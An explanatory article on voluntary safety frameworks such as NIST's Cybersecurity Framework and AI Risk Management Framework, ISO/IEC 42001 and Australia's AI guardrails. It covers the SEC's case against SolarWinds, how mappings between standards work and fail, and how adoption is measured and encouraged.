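# Voluntary AI safety frameworks built on existing standards, and how their adoption is measured

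## What these frameworks are and where they came from

A voluntary safety framework is a published description of what an organisation should achieve in managing some kind of risk, but organisations are free to ignore it. Many are standards-referencing frameworks, which contain few technical rules of their own. They set goals, such as keeping an inventory of the computers on a network, and cite existing standards for how to meet them.

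The best-known example is the Cybersecurity Framework, first published in February 2014 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency without regulatory powers. NIST took a similar approach to artificial intelligence in its AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, and Australia has a Voluntary AI Safety Standard. Most organisations have no legal duty to use these frameworks, so governments have tried to count how many do and to find out whether those organisations are safer as a result. Counting them is difficult, partly because "using" a framework can mean anything from reorganising a security department to adding a sentence to a website.

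### A company that "follows" a framework

SolarWinds, an American software company, told customers in a "Security Statement" on its website that it followed the NIST Cybersecurity Framework. In February 2020, Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service hid code in a file that went out with the company's software updates. SolarWinds estimated that this affected nearly 18,000 customers, according to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022).

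In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, sued the company and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown. It alleged, among other things, that the sentence about the framework misled investors. In *Cybersecurity Disclosure Overview*, Handler, Lapitskaya and colleagues trace that charge to internal assessments in which the company fell short of most NIST controls. A control is a specific safeguard, such as a rule on who may log in to what. For 2019, the company assessed itself on 43 access controls from a NIST catalogue, Special Publication 800-53, and rated two "in place", according to The Stack's *Court sustains fraud charges against SolarWinds CISO over materially misleading security statement*. Under "Identification and Authentication", it rated none "in place".

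The judge let part of the case proceed in July 2024. According to Mondaq's *SEC Dismisses Cyber Disclosure Case Against SolarWinds and CISO*, he found that the SEC had plausibly alleged a false and misleading Security Statement, "at least as to access controls and password practices". That wording does not settle whether the sentence about the framework was also misleading. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SolarWinds Dismissed* (2025) describes a later joint statement of undisputed facts. In it, the SEC accepted that SolarWinds had carried out practices from its Security Statement during the relevant period, including use of the Cybersecurity Framework. On 20 November 2025 the SEC and the defendants agreed to end the case permanently. The SEC's notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), cites only the Commission's discretion, and no court ruled on what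 a company must do to say it "follows" the framework.

A company can use the Cybersecurity Framework and have only two of 43 controls in place, because the framework is a way of organising and describing security work. Special Publication 800-53, one of the documents to which the framework refers its users, is a list of particular safeguards. A company that measures itself against such a list and records large gaps is arguably doing what NIST hoped companies would do, but a customer reading the website probably expected more of the safeguards to be in place.

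A reader could infer from the sentence alone that someone at SolarWinds knew the framework and that staff had probably used it to describe or assess the company's security. But they could not tell which of the framework's outcomes the company had reached, which of its products and networks the claim covered, or whether anyone outside the company had checked.

Other large companies tend to word the claim more carefully. Handler and colleagues read the annual reports that 97 members of the S&P 100, an index of large US companies, filed for fiscal years ending on or after 15 December 2023. Of these, 51 mentioned the Cybersecurity Framework, although SEC rules do not require a company to name any framework. Companies wrote that their programme "leveraged", "aligns with", was "informed by" or was "based on" the framework. None of these phrases has a settled meaning, and a company could defend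 "informed by" if its security staff had once read the document.

### Standards, regulations and certificates

Part of the confusion comes from words that sound alike and carry very different consequences. The table gives the sense that each has here.

| Term | Meaning | Who writes or grants it | Who checks | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | A published document, with the agreement of a recognised body, that sets requirements or guidance for repeated use | Expert committees, for example at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) | The user, or an auditor whom the user or a customer hires | Nothing in law by itself; perhaps a lost contract |
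| Standards-referencing framework | A statement of outcomes or practices that points to existing standards for how to reach them | Often a government agency, in consultation with industry | Usually only the user | Usually nothing direct |
| Regulation | A rule with the force of law | A legislature, or an agency acting under its authority | A regulator or a court | Fines, orders, sometimes loss of a licence |
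| Certification | A written statement by an outside body that an organisation or product meets a standard | A certification body | The certification body's auditors | The body refuses or withdraws the certificate |
| Accreditation | Formal recognition that a certification body is competent and impartial | An accreditation body, often a national one | The accreditation body's assessors | The certification body loses its recognition, and its certificates lose credibility |

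Unlike a regulation, a framework is voluntary. Pipeline companies, for example, can choose whether to use the Cybersecurity Framework, but they must follow the security directives that the Department of Homeland Security issued in 2021. According to GAO, these directives require operators of critical pipelines to name a cybersecurity coordinator, report incidents to the government and test whether their existing practices work.

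The same framework can also be voluntary for some organizations and compulsory for others. In May 2017, President Donald Trump's Executive Order 13800 directed the heads of federal agencies to use the NIST framework to manage their cybersecurity risks. The order did not require banks or water companies to do the same. *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, therefore calls the framework "voluntary for most organizations".

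A document's title is a poor guide to whether it is a standard or a framework. Australia's *Voluntary AI Safety Standard*, a set of ten "guardrails" from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, is a framework in the sense of the table. On its page for the standard, the department promises organisations certainty about what they "must do to comply" with the guardrails, which it calls voluntary in the same paragraph. "Comply" there can only mean doing what the guardrails describe, and it implies no penalty for an organisation that does something else.

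A private body can certify an organisation against a framework that sets no pass mark, as the American organisation HITRUST does for NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. A sample report from HITRUST (2024), made out to a fictional corporation, describes the steps. HITRUST matches its own set of controls to the framework's categories, and an outside assessor it has authorised validates how mature the client's controls are. HITRUST then adds up the scores for each category and compares them with its own criteria, for a stated scope. The certificate is much stronger evidence than a claim on the client's website, because an outsider has examined the controls. But HITRUST sets the threshold, so a customer who wants to know what the certificate means has to read HITRUST's criteria and the scope as well as NIST's framework.

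### Executive Order 13636 and the 2014 Act

The Cybersecurity Framework began with Executive Order 13636, which President Barack Obama signed on 12 February 2013 (*Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity*, Federal Register, 2013). The order covered critical infrastructure, meaning systems and assets so vital that their loss would gravely harm national security, the economy, or public health or safety. Private companies own most of this infrastructure in the United States, so the government could not secure it simply by giving orders to its own staff.

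Obama told NIST to lead the development of a framework, publish a preliminary version within 240 days and finish within a year. NIST was to incorporate "voluntary consensus standards and industry best practices to the fullest extent possible". A consensus standard is one that interested parties have agreed on through an open process. The guidance also had to be technology-neutral so that suppliers could compete to meet it. The White House's *Cybersecurity*, an official summary of the order, acknowledges that some companies already had strong controls. This partly explains the design, since the government could collect and arrange existing good practice instead of writing new technical rules.

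NIST published the framework on 12 February 2014, a year to the day after the order.

The government meant from the start to measure both participation and performance. The order told the Secretary of Homeland Security to set up a voluntary programme, with incentives, to support adoption of the framework. It also required the federal agencies responsible for each sector to report every year on participation. These reports covered only operators whose failure could be catastrophic and whom the Secretary had confidentially told so. The order also required NIST to include guidance for measuring how well an organisation was implementing the framework.

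The order also left open the possibility of regulation. Agencies that already regulated critical infrastructure had to review their requirements against the preliminary framework and report whether they had clear authority to set requirements based on it. The order gave them no new powers, but an agency that already had suitable powers could make the voluntary guidance binding.

Congress put NIST's work into law through the *Cybersecurity Enhancement Act of 2014*, enacted on 18 December, so that it no longer rested only on an executive order that a later president could revoke. The Act requires NIST to support, on an ongoing basis, a "voluntary, consensus-based, industry-led" set of standards and practices for reducing cyber risk to critical infrastructure at reasonable cost. NIST must consult industry, incorporate existing consensus standards and align with voluntary international standards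 as far as possible. It may not require specific solutions or products, or dictate their design. The Act gives no agency regulatory authority and authorises no extra money.

One clause relevant to measuring adoption bars federal, state, tribal and local agencies from using information that a company shares with NIST for this work to regulate that company. This protection presumably makes companies more willing to share information, but it doesn't require them to. NIST also received no power to make companies disclose whether or how they use the framework.

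The Act directed GAO, Congress's audit office, to study how far the standards had remained voluntary and industry-led, how far agencies had promoted them and sectors had adopted them, why sectors did or did not adopt them, and how far they had "proved successful in protecting critical infrastructure from cyber threats". The first report was due within a year, and others every two years for six years after that. GAO published reports in December 2015, February 2018, February 2020 and February 2022. In the last, GAO found that the responsible agencies had determined the extent of adoption in only three of 16 sectors.

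### From cybersecurity to AI

NIST has since widened the framework's audience. It revised the text in April 2018 and published version 2.0 in February 2024. NIST (2024) describes version 2.0 as a taxonomy of outcomes for organisations of any size and in any sector. NIST still does not prescribe how they should reach those outcomes.

By then the agency had applied the approach to AI. The AI Risk Management Framework is a guide for organisations that design, develop, use or evaluate AI products, and it creates no legal duty. When the framework was released, the law firm Akin Gump nonetheless expected, in *New AI Guidance*, that people would use it to judge whether a company had behaved reasonably. Such use can give a voluntary document some legal weight without legislation.

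The two lines of work have started to merge. In December 2025, Goodwin reports, NIST released a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile. A profile selects outcomes from a framework for one organisation, sector or technology. This one applies the Cybersecurity Framework to the security of AI systems and to the use of AI in cyber defence. Separately, in October 2025 the Australian department published guidance with six essential practices, which updates and simplifies its ten guardrails.

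From 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers of the most capable AI models also began to publish frontier safety frameworks, policies in which a developer says how it will assess and limit severe risks from its own models. These too are largely voluntary in origin, but each developer writes its own, whereas NIST assembled its framework from standards that many parties had agreed. The *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, a questionnaire for AI developers from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, already covers both kinds. It has one box for setting thresholds of dangerous capability that trigger safeguards and another for aligning with outside documents such as NIST's AI framework.

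### Who uses a framework, how, and to what effect

To answer Congress, GAO needed a definition of adoption that an agency could measure, so it distinguished between the level and type of adoption. The level is the number or proportion of entities within a sector that have adopted the framework. The type is how those entities have used or adopted it.

The level of adoption is the easier of the two to understand, but measuring it requires a known population and a test of who counts as a user. NIST's count of about 1.6 million downloads by October 2021 has neither. It may include one person three times, even if they never act on the file, and miss a company that works from a consultant's summary.

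The dispute between the SEC and SolarWinds was about the type of use. An organisation might work through every outcome in the framework, apply it to one division, or borrow its headings for a report to the board. GAO's definition does not rank these uses or set boundaries between them, so survey designers have to choose the categories, and two surveys could classify the same companies differently. If the only question were "do you use the framework?", SolarWinds would be counted the same as a company with all 43 access controls in place.

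Finding out whether harm falls requires outcome evidence, meaning data on incidents, losses or tested performance. Neither a count of users nor a single incident can replace it. The attack on SolarWinds does not prove the framework useless, because a foreign intelligence service might have broken into a company with far better controls. Another company might go a year without an incident more because of luck than because of the NIST framework. To credit the framework with a fall in harm, an investigator would need to know what would have happened to similar organisations without it.

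## How a framework refers to existing standards

The Cybersecurity Framework uses informative references to point to safeguards in other documents. Each reference links one outcome in a framework to the part of a standard that helps achieve it. Readers need these links to understand what a framework means in practice, but the links vary a good deal in quality.

### From a function to a control

Version 2.0 of the Cybersecurity Framework has three levels. The top level has six functions: Govern (setting strategy and responsibilities), Identify (knowing what the organisation owns and what threatens it), Protect (using safeguards), Detect (finding attacks), Respond (acting on them) and Recover (restoring what they damaged). NIST divides the functions into 22 categories and the categories into 106 subcategories. Each subcategory has its own code and describes one outcome, usually in a single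 sentence.

Backups, for example, fall under Protect (PR). Protect has five categories, including Data Security (PR.DS), which has four outcomes. One of them is PR.DS-11: "Backups of data are created, protected, maintained, and tested". This describes a state that an organisation should reach, but does not specify how many copies to keep, where to keep them, or who should test them. NIST warns that the outcomes are not a checklist of actions, and that their order does not imply their importance.

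Control CP-9, "System Backup", in NIST's catalogue of controls, Special Publication 800-53, is much more specific. It requires an organisation to copy its users' data, the data that the system needs to run, and the system's documentation, and to protect the copies. The organisation chooses how often to make them. The catalogue also contains optional additions to the control, called enhancements. Open Security Architecture, a project that publishes its own mappings between security documents, lists one that requires two people to authorise the deletion of a backup and another that requires encryption.

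A company outside the United States may prefer ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security. Control A.8.13, "Information backup", in Annex A of the 2022 edition covers keeping copies of information, software and systems and testing them regularly under an agreed policy. Open Security Architecture matches CP-9 to both A.8.13 and PR.DS-11, linking the framework's outcome to a named control in each standard. The project made this match itself, without authority from NIST or ISO, but anyone with the three texts can check it.

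The links are rarely one to one. Open Security Architecture connects CP-9 to four controls in ISO/IEC 27001 and to five outcomes in the framework, including RC.RP-03, under which staff check that a backup is intact before restoring from it. Its *NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0* matches PR.DS-11 to both CP-9 and CP-6, which covers alternate storage sites. NIST acknowledges that a control may be only one of many references that an organisation needs for an outcome. A company with CP-9 in place therefore can't conclude from the link alone that it has achieved PR.DS-11.

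### Profiles and tiers

An organisation does not have to pursue all 106 outcomes. NIST expects it to choose among them and record its choice in a profile. A Current Profile records the outcomes it is achieving or trying to achieve, and to what extent. A Target Profile records the outcomes it wants to achieve. The organisation then compares the two and writes a plan to close the gap.

In a draft guide from March 2026, NIST (2026) recommends that organisations consult the references when deciding whether they have implemented each outcome fully, partially or not at all. They can then build their plan by following the references from the Target Profile to the matching controls in Special Publication 800-53. For example, a company that copies its files every night but has never tried to restore them would probably mark PR.DS-11 "partial", since the outcome includes testing backups, and add a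 restoration test to its plan. Another company with the same practices might mark it "full", and NIST would not correct the rating.

NIST allows an organisation to write as many profiles as it likes, each with its own scope, so one might cover only the financial systems. A sector can also share a profile. NIST's *Ransomware Cybersecurity Framework Community Profile* lists the outcomes that matter most against ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock an organisation out of its own data. A hospital could start from that list and adapt it.

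NIST also offers four tiers, named Partial, Risk Informed, Repeatable and Adaptive, for describing how rigorously an organisation manages cyber risk. At Tier 1, an organisation handles risk case by case and knows little about the risks from its suppliers. At Tier 4, it monitors cyber risk alongside financial risk and adapts as threats change. NIST encourages an organisation to move up only when its risks or mandates are greater, or when the benefit justifies the cost, so Tier 2 may be a sensible choice for a small firm.

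### What a mapping between two documents means

Large organisations often work with several standards at once. To avoid doing the same job twice, they use a crosswalk, a table that matches the parts of one framework or standard to the parts of another. NIST's draft guide describes a company that already uses the Cybersecurity Framework and wants to adopt ISO/IEC 27001. The company exports a crosswalk from NIST's online tool and checks which of the standard's requirements it already meets, which it doesn't, and whether any conflict.

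How much such a table can prove depends on the kind of link in each row. In the NIST report *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) call the simplest style of mapping a "concept crosswalk", which shows only that two items are related. Their example links ID.RA-01, the outcome of finding and recording vulnerabilities, to CA-2, a control on assessing whether other controls work. A good assessment will probably find some vulnerabilities, but the link doesn't show whether it will find enough of them. They recommend this style for pointing readers to more information, or for mappers with few resources.

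The Cybersecurity Framework's informative references are concept crosswalks. They are suggestions for further reading, and NIST did not design them to be used as proof of equivalence.

A more informative style uses set theory, the mathematics of collections and their overlaps. The mapper chooses one of five relationships for each pair of items. The table's examples come from NIST's mapping between version 1.1 of its Cybersecurity Framework and its Privacy Framework, which covers risks to people's privacy. The last row is an illustration, because Scarfone and colleagues give no example of an unrelated pair.

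| Relationship of A to B | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | A and B have the same content, perhaps in different words | A: managing identities and credentials for authorised devices, users and processes (PR.AC-1). B: the same for authorised individuals, processes and devices (PR.AC-P1) |
| Superset | A contains everything in B and more | A: managing and protecting physical access to assets (PR.AC-2). B: managing physical access to data and devices (PR.AC-P2) |
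| Subset | B contains everything in A and more | The pair above in reverse, with the privacy outcome as A |
| Intersects | A and B overlap, and each has content that the other lacks | A: safeguards to ensure the delivery of critical services (PR). B: safeguards for data processing (PR-P) |
| No relationship | A and B have no content in common | A: notifying stakeholders of a security incident. B: managing physical access to data and devices |

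The mapper must also give a rationale, which can be syntactic (comparing the wording), semantic (comparing the meaning) or functional (comparing the results of carrying the items out). The choice of rationale can change which relationship the mapper reports. For example, PR.AC-1 and PR.AC-P1 differ mainly in that the first refers to "users" and the second to "individuals". They only intersect when compared word for word, but they are equal when compared by meaning, provided that the two documents use those words for the same people. If "users" covers only some of the "individuals", the first outcome is a subset of the second. NIST's glossary entry *Relationship* accordingly defines the relationship as a comparison that the mapping's developer "asserts".

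"Intersects" is the easiest relationship to misread. If one standard requires backups and staff training, and another requires backups and encryption, they intersect because both require backups. A company could meet the first standard in full and still fail the second because it doesn't encrypt its files.

The row in the table has the same problem. An electricity company might protect its power supply well but handle its customers' data carelessly. NIST's mapping contains another case with a functional rationale, meaning that the overlap is in results and not just in wording. The cybersecurity category on access covers physical and logical assets and the facilities around them, while the privacy category covers data and devices, so a water company could secure every laptop and database but leave a pumping station open to anyone.

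A company can claim that meeting requirement A also meets requirement B only if A is equal to B or a superset of it, and the claim covers the same systems. For example, a mapping can show that managing physical access to all assets includes managing access to devices. But a company that did this work at only one of its twenty offices can't use the mapping to claim that it meets the device requirement at the other nineteen.

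Chains of mappings are even weaker. A third standard might require encryption and a visitor log. It would intersect with the second standard through encryption, and the second intersects with the first through backups, but the first and third have nothing in common. For the related case of mappings that show how one item supports another, Scarfone and colleagues warn users not to assume that A supports B in the same way that B supports C.

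That "supportive" style shows whether doing one thing will help achieve another, which is what most companies want to know. A mapper can record that A is an example of how to achieve B, that A is an integral part of B, or that A must come before B. An authority that issues digital certificates, for instance, is an example of how to manage credentials, since an organisation could manage them without it. Most set-theory links convert into this style automatically, but an expert has to re-examine any pair marked "intersects", because that label shows that two items overlap but not how.

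### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST gave the AI Risk Management Framework the same three levels of functions, categories and subcategories. It has four functions:

- Govern covers policies, responsibilities and the organisation's attitude to risk.
- Map covers the setting in which an AI system will operate, and the risks that could arise there.
- Measure covers testing and tracking those risks.
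- Manage covers deciding which risks to deal with first, and acting on them.

The first outcome in Govern is that an organisation understands, manages and documents the legal requirements that involve AI. The organisation decides how to achieve this. NIST publishes suggested actions for each outcome in a separate playbook.

The AI framework differs from the Cybersecurity Framework mainly in having less existing material to refer to. In 2014 NIST could draw on decades of work on computer security. It released the AI framework in January 2023, but ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission did not publish ISO/IEC 42001, the main international standard for managing AI, until December of that year. NIST has therefore added many of the links afterwards, by hosting crosswalks to documents such as ISO/IEC 42001 and Singapore's AI Verify testing framework.

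NIST's Generative AI Profile, published in July 2024, applies the framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. It lists twelve risks that such systems create or make worse, including confidently stated falsehoods and easier access to information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each risk, it suggests actions linked to the framework's subcategories. This makes the profile much more specific than the framework, though its suggestions are also voluntary.

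In early 2026 NIST was preparing a revision of the AI framework. Its draft guide that March mentions the framework without a new version number, so version 1.0 was presumably still current. The guide lists the framework alongside the Cyber AI Profile and a set of control overlays for securing AI systems, which adapt the controls in Special Publication 800-53 to AI. The overlays could link AI security risks to named safeguards more directly. They would help less with problems such as unfair decisions, which a secure system can still make.

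### ISO/IEC 42001 and requirements that an auditor can check

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines with which an organisation controls its development or use of AI. Its main clauses require top management to set an AI policy. They also require the organisation to assess the risks of its AI systems and their possible effects on people and society, keep records, audit itself at planned intervals and correct any problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation must justify including or excluding each one.

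ISO/IEC 42001 sets out requirements that an auditor can check, which is why certification bodies issue certificates for it. For example, an auditor can record a failure if an organisation has skipped its internal audit. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, by contrast, contains no requirements that a user could fail.

However, the requirements are mostly about process. The standard sets no minimum accuracy for a medical model and no limit on what a chatbot may explain about explosives. An organisation decides which risks to accept, using criteria that it must document. In principle, it could assess a risk, record it, accept it and release a bad product while still conforming to the standard. An auditor would be more likely to object if the organisation had never assessed the risk.

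### Australia's ten guardrails and six practices

Australia published its Voluntary AI Safety Standard in September 2024, when both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 were available to build on. Australian Government's *The 10 guardrails* sets out what an organisation should do:

1. Establish accountability for AI, including a strategy and training.
2. Identify and reduce risks through a risk management process.
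3. Protect AI systems and govern the quality and origin of data.
4. Test systems before deployment and monitor them afterwards.
5. Make human control or intervention possible.
6. Tell people when they are dealing with AI or with content that it generated.
7. Let affected people challenge decisions and uses.
8. Share information with other organisations in the supply chain.
9. Keep records that allow third parties to assess compliance.
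10. Engage with stakeholders, with attention to safety, diversity, inclusion and fairness.

The government says an organisation has to adopt all ten guardrails to adopt the standard completely. It wrote the standard mainly for deployers, the organisations that use AI systems to provide a product or service. Most deployers buy their systems from someone else, so the standard also advises them on what to settle with suppliers. Under the second guardrail, for example, a buyer should find out which risks the supplier has identified and write the agreed processes into the contract.

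The Australian standard refers to some documents more precisely than others. The government states that the guardrails as a whole "align with" ISO/IEC 42001 and version 1.0 of the NIST framework, which gives a reader little information. Some references to Australian documents are far more exact. Under one numbered action in the third guardrail, organisations document how they have applied the Essential Eight Maturity Model to each AI system. The Essential Eight is the Australian government's list of basic defences against cyber attack, such as regular backups. Under another action, organisations do the same for the Australian Privacy Principles, and an outsider could ask to see either document.

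On 21 October 2025 the Australian Government condensed the ten guardrails into six practices in its *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025). Under the guidance, an organisation should decide who is accountable, understand impacts and plan for them, measure and manage risks, share essential information, test and monitor, and maintain human control. The guidance has a short version, "Foundations", for small businesses and non-profit organisations, and another, "Implementation practices", for specialists.

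The change improved the guidance, which now covers developers of AI as well as deployers and marks the practices that are particularly relevant to one or the other. Small companies have a shorter text to start from. The government has also published a crosswalk to international standards, which is more useful than a general statement of alignment, and added simple screening questions for judging how risky a system is, such as whether it makes decisions without meaningful human oversight.

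The government states that the specialist version incorporates every practice from the earlier standard. If so, specialists have at least as much to do as before, and the simplification is mainly in the arrangement and the short version. But several duties no longer have their own headings. The seventh guardrail was entirely about letting people challenge a decision, and the ninth was about keeping records for outside assessors. Neither duty appears in the titles of the six practices, so a manager who reads only the titles could miss both. A company that announced in 2024 that it had adopted all ten guardrails now needs to map them to the six practices to explain what its claim means under the new version.

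### How the links fail

People who maintain mappings between frameworks and standards often have to update them because of renumbering. In version 1.1 of the Cybersecurity Framework, the outcome on backups had the code PR.IP-4, and the matching control in the 2013 edition of ISO/IEC 27001 was A.12.3.1. The codes are now PR.DS-11 and A.8.13. The substance has changed little, but a spreadsheet from 2020 would have the wrong code for both. NIST also introduced an outcome called PR.DS-09 in the public draft of version 2.0 and withdrew it from the final text, so anyone who had mapped to the draft was left with a reference to an outcome that no longer existed. A revision of the AI Risk Management Framework could create the same problems for crosswalks that refer to version 1.0.

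NIST moved the references out of the framework and now maintains them online. When it released the draft of version 2.0, it explained that they needed frequent updating. NIST can now update the references without revising the framework, but "the references in version 2.0" no longer means a fixed list. Two companies that consulted them two years apart may have used different lists, so an auditor would need to know when each company downloaded its copy.

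Cost is a further barrier. NIST's publications are free, but according to the encyclopaedia article *NIST Cybersecurity Framework*, most of the other references require a purchase or a paid membership. The cost matters more when a mapping doesn't characterise its relationships because, as Scarfone and colleagues point out, users then still have to read both documents to understand how the two items are related. A small company without the ISO text can learn that PR.DS-11 is related to A.8.13, but not how. The free control catalogue partly solves this, at least for cybersecurity. ISO also sells ISO/IEC 42001, and a small business probably gets more help from the Australian government's practices, which are written out in full, than from any crosswalk.

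A loose mapping is harder to spot than an outdated one, because nothing in it looks wrong. Open Security Architecture also links CP-9, the control on backups, to the first four paragraphs of Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act. Those paragraphs require high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and the fourth mentions backup plans as one possible way to make a system robust. But a company could have excellent backups of an inaccurate model, and someone who counted filled cells in the table would still consider Article 15 covered.

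Official review is unlikely to catch an error in a mapping. NIST's *CSF 2.0 Informative References* (2024) explains that NIST does only a limited check that outside submissions to its catalogue follow its submission rules. It does not test whether outsiders' mappings are correct, and listing one does not imply endorsement. NIST opens each submission to public comment for 30 days before publishing it as final. Commenters may well catch errors in a popular mapping, but an obscure one may attract no readers.

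This matters more as people use software to make the comparison. In its draft guide, NIST encourages practitioners to export its reference data and use AI tools to compare frameworks, and expects that real identifiers will help the tools avoid "hallucinated mappings". Real identifiers should make it harder for a tool to invent a control, but they can't make a loose link more precise. A tool that joins several "intersects" links could still produce a confident answer about two documents that have nothing in common, as in the example of encryption and visitors' logs.

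The last failure, and the most serious for advanced AI, is that the documents a framework refers to have little detail on the gravest risks of the most capable models. Better mapping would not fix this, because a framework that works by reference can be only as specific as its sources. The Australian government's guidance warns that general-purpose systems may have unknown capabilities, that even their developers do not fully understand them, and that nobody can evaluate every possible use before release. Yet the documents it draws on mostly tell organisations to run a good process for finding and treating risks. They don't specify a test for whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, or a score at which a developer should stop.

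NIST's Generative AI Profile includes weapons information among its twelve risks. In its AI framework, NIST advises organisations to halt work on a system with unacceptable risks, such as catastrophic ones, until they can manage them. But it lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate, so two developers could apply the framework to the same model as NIST intended and reach opposite decisions about releasing it.

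### The defence of flexible outcomes

Supporters of the design think that this freedom is worth its drawbacks. A dentist with two computers might satisfy PR.DS-11 with a cloud backup service and a yearly test, while an electricity company might need copies at several sites, some of them offline, and regular drills. A single rule for both would be either far too strict for the dentist or dangerously weak for the electricity company. NIST wrote the outcomes to be neutral between sectors, countries and technologies so that both could use the same document.

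In *Building a Cybersecurity Concept System with CSF 2.0*, Scarfone says the request she hears most often is "Tell me what to do", and she objects that "no two people want or need to be told the same thing". She also values the framework as a taxonomy without copyright, which other organisations can freely use as a common point for their mappings. Mapping ten standards to one framework takes ten mappings, while comparing every pair directly would take 45. However, this saves work only if the mappings are precise enough to show how two standards relate to each other through the framework. Loose references would mostly help people find the right page.

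Her objection is more convincing for a whole security programme than for its basic parts. Australia's Essential Eight gives every organisation the same short list of measures, and many small organisations would probably get more from it than from choosing among 106 outcomes. The two approaches can be combined, as in the third guardrail, where a broad goal about protecting AI systems leads to a short, definite list.

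Flexible outcomes can also become specific once an organisation has made its choices. NIST suggests that buyers use a Target Profile to tell suppliers what they expect, and that suppliers use a Current Profile to show customers what they can do and where they need to improve. If SolarWinds had given its customers a Current Profile that stated its scope and accurately rated its access control as "partial", they would have learned far more than they did from the sentence on its website. But a company with large gaps has a reason to keep its profile private.

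## How adoption is encouraged without a legal duty

No law requires organisations to measure themselves against a voluntary framework, and many never start. In its 2018 review of the Cybersecurity Framework, GAO recorded four obstacles that organisations had reported to their industry councils and lead agencies. Some had too little money or staff, and some lacked the knowledge and skills to apply the framework. Others faced regulations or industry requirements that hindered adoption, or had priorities that came before cyber risk.

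Shortages of staff and skills affect small firms most. According to National Law Review's *GAO Reports Challenges and Successes in Cybersecurity Framework Adoption*, small businesses in a supply chain often cannot spare anyone to work on a voluntary framework, and several organisations were unsure whether it suited their business. Competing priorities are harder to deal with, because even a company with plenty of money and skilled staff may put a new product ahead of adopting a framework.

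### Guidance and technical help

The simplest way to encourage adoption is to offer free advice, which organisations can use without having to demonstrate anything. GAO found that by 2018, 12 of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors had guidance on using the Cybersecurity Framework. Three of those 12 encouraged companies to align the framework with guidelines their sector already used, which should reduce conflicts between requirements. Three more sectors were still deciding what guidance to apply and one planned none, according to FedScoop's *Agencies need to better track adoption of cyber framework in critical infrastructure*.

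None of the nine lead agencies had measured use of the framework in its sector, so nobody could tell how well the guidance worked. GAO pointed out that, without this information, the agencies also could not tailor their advice.

The Environmental Protection Agency offered water utilities free technical assessments. By October 2021 it had determined that 146 of the 264 eligible utilities, or 55%, had adopted the framework. To credit the assessments with this adoption, the agency would need to know how many of those utilities already used the framework, or how many similar utilities adopted it without help.

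Advice can solve a shortage of skill and part of a shortage of staff. It gives a busy company no new reason to care.

### Contracts and customers

A government can give companies a reason to adopt a standard through its own purchases. The US Department of Defense's purchasing rules call for contractors to implement NIST's Special Publication 800-171, a list of security requirements for companies that hold sensitive government information. A contractor that meets these requirements can compete for defence work. By November 2019, according to GAO, the department had a process for monitoring which contracts adhered to the rules, except contracts for off-the-shelf commercial products.

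The department uses the same data to estimate adoption of the Cybersecurity Framework, because the requirements correspond to the framework's functions. The inference is loose, since a contractor could meet every requirement without reading the framework. But its staff would still have done specific security work under a buyer's oversight, which is probably worth more than a statement that the company "aligns with" NIST.

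There is less evidence for AI. Dhiman (2026) writes in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* that US agencies and procurement processes increasingly treat NIST's AI Risk Management Framework as an expected baseline. The article compares documents and does not count contracts that use the framework.

Private customers can make similar demands of their suppliers, who have an incentive to meet them to win the sale. Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout* claims that ISO/IEC 42001 has become a "vendor requirement in enterprise buying reviews". Bright Defense sells compliance services, so it has a commercial interest in the claim. Testing it would require a survey of buyers.

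Customers can also reward a supplier for managing cyber risk well only if they can see how it does so. In 2017 President Trump asked for a report on whether federal policy did enough to promote "market transparency" about how infrastructure companies, especially publicly traded ones, manage cyber risk. SolarWinds' customers had one sentence on a website to go by. If they had sent a questionnaire asking for more, SolarWinds could have afforded to answer it, but a ten-person supplier that receives the same questionnaire may have nobody to fill it in.

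### Insurance terms

Insurers can offer better prices and terms on cyber insurance to companies that have certain safeguards. They commonly ask applicants whether staff need a second proof of identity to log in remotely, for example, and whether the company keeps backups offline. Applicants have some reason to answer truthfully, because a false answer may give the insurer grounds to contest a claim.

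An insurer loses money when a company's safeguards fail, so it has a stronger reason to check them than most of the company's customers do. But a company can answer an insurer's questions about logins and backups well without using any framework. A lower premium therefore encourages companies to buy those safeguards, and only indirectly to adopt the Cybersecurity Framework.

Insurance can also weaken the effect of legal protection. If an insurer will pay most of the damages after a breach, the company has less to gain from a law that shields it from those damages.

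### Ohio's defence against breach lawsuits

A safe harbour is a legal rule that protects or favours an organisation that can show it followed a named framework. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 was the first US state law to encourage cybersecurity controls in this way, according to *Ohio Enacts Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Law for Data Breach Litigation*, a client note from the law firm Vorys.

The rules are in *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, a chapter of the Ohio Revised Code. A business must create, maintain and comply with a written cybersecurity programme that "reasonably conforms" to a recognised framework. Recognised frameworks include NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, its Special Publications 800-53 and 800-171, and the ISO/IEC 27000 family of standards. After a publisher revises a listed document, the business has one year to conform to the new version.

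In return, the business gets an affirmative defence, which lets a defendant defeat a claim by proving certain facts even if the plaintiff's allegations are true. The defence applies to tort claims, such as negligence, that allege a failure to use reasonable security controls led to a data breach. It does not cover customers' claims for breach of contract or actions by federal regulators. A business without a programme faces no penalty under the chapter, and nobody can sue it for failing to have one.

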